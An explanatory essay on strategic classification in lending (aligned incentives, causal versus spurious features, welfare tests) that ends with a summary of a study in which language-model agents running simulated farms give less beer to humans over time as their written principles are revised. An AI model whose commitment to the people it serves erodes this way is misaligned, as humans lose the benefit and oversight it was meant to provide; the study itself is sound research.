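Some people who face an algorithm want its prediction to be correct, whatever it is. A shopper looking for a coat, for example, doesn't want to be shown one she will dislike. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) study such cases in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. They call a task incentive-aligned if some rule is at least as accurate after people adapt as the best rule would be if nobody adapted.

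Adapting can improve accuracy because people have information about themselves that the system lacks. Suppose half of the users are near the system's dividing line and half are further away. The system classifies 60% of the first group and 95% of the second correctly, so its overall accuracy is 77.5%. Users' own guesses about what suits them are right 85% of the time, but only those near the line can easily change their features enough to cross it. If they cross whenever they disagree with the system's decision, accuracy near the line rises to 85% and overall accuracy to 90%, which is higher than the system or the users could achieve alone.

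Levanon and Rosenfeld tested this with 290 people's real ratings of coats and simulated how those people would adapt. The simulated users adjusted their profiles until the system's predictions matched coats they had already tried. A training method that accounted for these adjustments was up to 6.4% more accurate than a standard one, and most of the gain appeared once users had 12 earlier coats to go by. A platform like this benefits from explaining its algorithm, because users who understand it adapt more helpfully, whereas a bank that discloses its rule may only make it easier to fake a good score.

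This definition of alignment covers accuracy but not the effort people spend on adapting. It also doesn't fit loans well, because an applicant usually wants the money even if she will default. She would want the correct decision, a rejection, only if D, the later harm to her from defaulting, were greater than b, the value of the loan. Applicants as a group can gain from a more accurate bank even when D is smaller than b, but only if the bank's rule makes some of them better borrowers.

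### Income, education and the causes of repayment

Whether an applicant's change of features counts as improvement or gaming depends on whether it affects the outcome. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding which features cause the outcome. A bank therefore can't rely on correlations in its past data to design such a rule.

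But a feature can be useful without being a cause, as the test and homework scores were in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on such a feature can encourage improvement whenever changing both the feature and its cause takes less effort than changing the feature alone. To predict a rule's effect, the bank has to know how much effort each change takes people, as well as what causes what.

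According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), research on causes and adaptation has focused almost exclusively on improvement, with little attention to accuracy. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Günlük and colleagues, 2026) considers both accuracy and applicants' welfare. It distinguishes *causal features*, which directly affect the outcome, from *spurious features*, which predict it only because something unobserved affects both. For example, a higher income may help a borrower repay. Education may predict repayment only because people from wealthier families tend to have more education and more financial support. In that case, an applicant who takes another course looks safer to the bank but is no more likely to repay.

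### A strict rule that turns rejected applicants into good ones

Góis and colleagues work through an example, rescaled here to incomes from 0 to 100. Half the applicants come from well-off backgrounds and repay if their income is at least 25. The others repay if theirs is at least 50. The bank sees income and education but not background. Raising income by one point costs an applicant 1, and a loan is worth 25.

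Suppose the bank ignores education and requires an income of 50, at which everyone repays. For applicants with incomes from 25 to 50, the loan is worth at least the effort of reaching the threshold, so they reach it. Half of them would have defaulted at their old income and will now repay. The other half would have repaid anyway, so their effort is a social cost. People below 25 don't try, and none of them would have repaid. The bank makes no mistakes even though it never learns anyone's background.

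The bank has to be strict because it can't tell good borrowers from bad ones between 25 and 50. A threshold of 50 would be a poor rule if nobody adapted, since it would reject many people who would repay. It works because those people then move out of the uncertain range.

Góis and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind makes no errors if the unobserved factor matters only within a limited range of the causal features and everyone in that range finds it worthwhile to leave. The rule then remains free of errors even if people become more eager for a loan, because extra effort to raise their income only makes them safer borrowers. In simulations, a rule that also used a spurious feature became less accurate when applicants were more motivated than the bank had expected.

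The guarantee no longer holds if background affects repayment at every income. A rule based on causes then ignores useful information, but Góis and colleagues prove that its error is bounded, while the error of a rule that uses spurious features can grow without limit. In their simulations, the rule that included a spurious feature did much worse than the causal rule when that feature was easy to change, and slightly better when the causal feature was easier to change.

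### A test of whether applicants gain

To judge whether both sides benefit, Góis and colleagues count the later consequences of a decision as well as the immediate ones. An applicant's long-term utility is

b (if accepted) − effort − D (if accepted but unable to repay).

The bank loses 1 for every wrong decision and ε for every correct rejection. A positive ε means the bank would rather lend to a good borrower than turn away a bad one.

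The test compares two banks. The naive bank chooses the rule that would be best if nobody adapted, and the anticipating bank chooses the rule that is best once people have adapted. Incentives are aligned if the average applicant's utility is at least as high with the anticipating bank as with the naive one. Góis and colleagues prove that if D and ε are both zero and the bank can use a flexible enough rule, applicants are always worse off on average with the anticipating bank, even when the features are causal. The anticipating bank is stricter, so fewer people get loans and some of those who do must work harder for them.

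Applicants may gain once D is positive. The condition follows from adding up the effects on each group when a bank with ε = 0 starts to anticipate adaptation.

| What happens to the applicant | Share of applicants | Change in her utility, apart from effort |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her loan, with no change in whether she repays | the remainder | 0 |
| Improves instead of faking, and now repays | s_I | + D |
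| Loses a loan she would have repaid | s_T | − b |
| Loses a loan she would have defaulted on | s_F | − b + D |

The total change is D(s_I + s_F) − b(s_T + s_F), minus any increase in average effort. It is positive when

D > [extra effort + b(s_T + s_F)] / (s_I + s_F).

Suppose, in an invented example, that b is 1 and the average applicant's effort rises by 0.05. Suppose also that 10% of applicants switch from faking to improving, 2% lose a loan they would have repaid, and 8% lose one they would have defaulted on. Applicants then gain on average if D is above (0.05 + 0.10) / 0.18, or about 0.83. They can therefore gain on average even though a loan that ends in default is still worth a little to the borrower.

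Improvement makes it possible for both sides to gain. When Ana's bank raises its threshold from 60 to 80, 20% of applicants lose a loan they would have defaulted on, and nobody improves. The effort these people save equals the extra effort qualified people make, so applicants as a group would gain only if D exceeded 10, the full value of the loan.

In the income example, the naive bank also counts education, so it requires an income of about 54 from the least educated applicants and 21 from the most educated.

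| | Naive bank | Bank that requires an income of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 87% | 75% |
| False acceptances, as a share of all applicants | 16% | 0% |
| Average effort | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Average utility if D = 0 | 18.7 | 15.6 |
| Average utility if D = 22 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

The average applicant does better under the strict bank once D exceeds about 19, compared with a loan value of 25. Góis and colleagues give a threshold equivalent to 21.5 because they slightly underestimate applicants' effort under the naive rule.

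Applicants in this example raise their incomes under either bank, and none fake an education, because income counts for so much more than education in the naive rule. With the naive bank, though, many stop at an income where they still can't repay. The strict rule helps here by requiring enough improvement, not by blocking useless effort.

### What the simulations add

Góis and colleagues also simulated applicants with one causal and one spurious feature. As the value of a loan rose, the most accurate rule put less weight on the spurious feature, and eventually none. Applicants gained from the bank's foresight only when D was high enough, as the condition implies.

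The results were more complicated at higher ε, when the bank particularly wanted good borrowers. A naive bank can find more of them only by taking more risks, so it makes more false acceptances. A bank that anticipates adaptation can instead encourage people to improve. Applicants then benefited from the anticipating bank if D was high, but if D was low they cared mainly about how many people got loans. At very high ε, both banks chose the same rule.

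Góis and colleagues also ran a test using incomes and ages from a public credit-risk dataset, with income as the cause of repayment and age as the spurious feature. The patterns were the same, but a formula still determined who repaid and how people adapted. The researchers had to generate these outcomes because nobody can observe whether the same person would have repaid with a different income. The simulations therefore confirm that the theory is consistent, but they do not show that borrowers behave this way.

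### Who still loses

Applicants in this model ignore D, the harm from a default, when they act. They do whatever gets them the loan, provided it takes less effort than b. Góis and colleagues count D only when they add up how everyone fared, so the condition is about welfare and doesn't show that applicants would choose the stricter bank. Ignoring the little effort she saves, an applicant who could easily have faked her way to a loan loses b − D when the bank turns her down, so she has reason to object whenever D is below b.

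If applicants did take D into account, they would fake less. Suppose a default would cost Ana 5. A loan she can't repay is then worth 5 to her instead of 10, so she would fake at most 10 points, and a threshold of 70 would be enough to keep her out. A naive bank would make fewer mistakes with applicants like this, and they would benefit less from a switch to a stricter rule.

Some applicants also clearly lose, which the average doesn't show. In the income example, about 10% of applicants become able to repay because of the strict rule, while 6% lose a loan they would have defaulted on and another 6% lose one they would have repaid. The second 6% are people from well-off backgrounds with incomes below 25, who would have raised their income just enough to repay but don't find it worth the effort to reach 50. A bank that could see applicants' backgrounds would know that 50 was too high a requirement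 for this group.

Applicants must also find the effort worthwhile. If raising income took one group twice as much effort, only its members with incomes of at least 37.5 would try to reach 50. Half of the people in the uncertain range would give up, including some who would have repaid. Delay could also discourage people, as it did Xie and colleagues' borrower, but this model assumes people can raise their incomes at once.

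The bank also has to observe whatever actually causes repayment. A forged payslip changes the income the bank sees without changing the applicant's ability to repay, so declared income can be as easy to game as any spurious feature. Checking incomes would then matter as much as choosing the right features.

The comparison also favors the anticipating bank, because people in the model adapt only once and the naive bank never reacts to the defaults that follow. "Long-term" here means that the calculation includes D, not that the two sides meet repeatedly. A real bank that lost money on 16% of its applicants would soon change its rule, perhaps to one almost as strict as the anticipating bank's. Anticipation doesn't reliably help people in richer models either, such as Somerstep and colleagues' simulated labor market.

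### Whether a considerate lender can survive competition

A bank can adopt the strict income rule out of self-interest, because it is also the bank's most accurate rule. It would need goodwill to choose a compromise such as a threshold of 70, which spares qualified customers effort but earns the bank 0.6 per applicant instead of 1.6 in the first table of this section. A competitor with a threshold of 80 could use its higher profits to expand. Many applicants would prefer the bank with the lower threshold, but they would include those who are going to default.

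In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies this kind of pressure in a model economy of AI agents and suggests that the results also apply to firms with social goals. In the model, each farm grows either barley or hops and must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. Each farm gives part of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that close, so a farm that gives more to humans grows more slowly.

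If generous farms trade with everybody, selfish ones outgrow them. Generous farms can defend themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones, but this isn't stable. A farm that keeps sharing but stops checking its partners loses nothing, and once enough farms do this, selfish farms can find partners again. Chassang shows that a stricter norm prevents this if farms also refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't enforce the same norm. A few newcomers with weaker principles then have almost nobody to trade with.

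The strict norm is still fragile if principles keep changing at random. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and make up a share p of all farms. Farms can trade only with their own kind, so an enforcer invests p/2 on average and a selfish farm invests 1 − p. The enforcers grow faster only while p is above two-thirds. Below that, they keep giving beer away and refusing trades, which speeds up their decline. With ten farms and rare changes equally likely in either direction, Chassang's formula implies that enforcers dominate only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

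Chassang therefore proposes conditional enforcement by "pragmatic" farms, which share their beer and shun selfish partners only when farms like them form a large enough majority. Otherwise they behave like selfish farms. In the same example, if they share only when they make up more than two-thirds of farms, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. In the model with two types, they dominate at least half of the time.

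To test these ideas, Chassang simulated 100 farms over 100 rounds, with OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna making the decisions. Each farm had a "constitution", a short list of written principles, which the model revised after every round based on the farm's results. All farms in a run started with the same constitution. The table averages ten runs for each starting constitution.

| Starting principles | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
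|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't enforce the norm | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Enforce the norm conditionally | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The strict norm raised the share that went to humans, but so many trades failed that humans received hardly any more beer than under simple enforcement. Conditional enforcement gave them about 25% more beer than the strict norm, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Only the conditional farms were told the average share given to humans in the previous round, and this reminder may explain part of the result. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B produced the same ranking.

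Generosity declined under every constitution. With the first three, the share of beer given to humans had fallen to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Conditional enforcement kept the share higher throughout. Chassang suggests that a principle can weaken in many more ways than it can recover. The simulation also speeds up this weakening, because 40 of the 100 farms change hands every round and each farm has a 25% chance that the model will rewrite one of its principles from scratch.

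Lenders could similarly promise to use a more considerate rule for as long as enough competitors do the same. This seems more durable than a promise that one bank keeps alone until it loses its market. But a bank can usually lend without other banks' cooperation, whereas a barley farm can't make beer without hops. Banks do need investors and credit bureaus, which could refuse to deal with lenders who treat applicants badly. As in Chassang's model, they could do this only if they could see which principles a lender really follows and no lender had grown large enough to manage without them.
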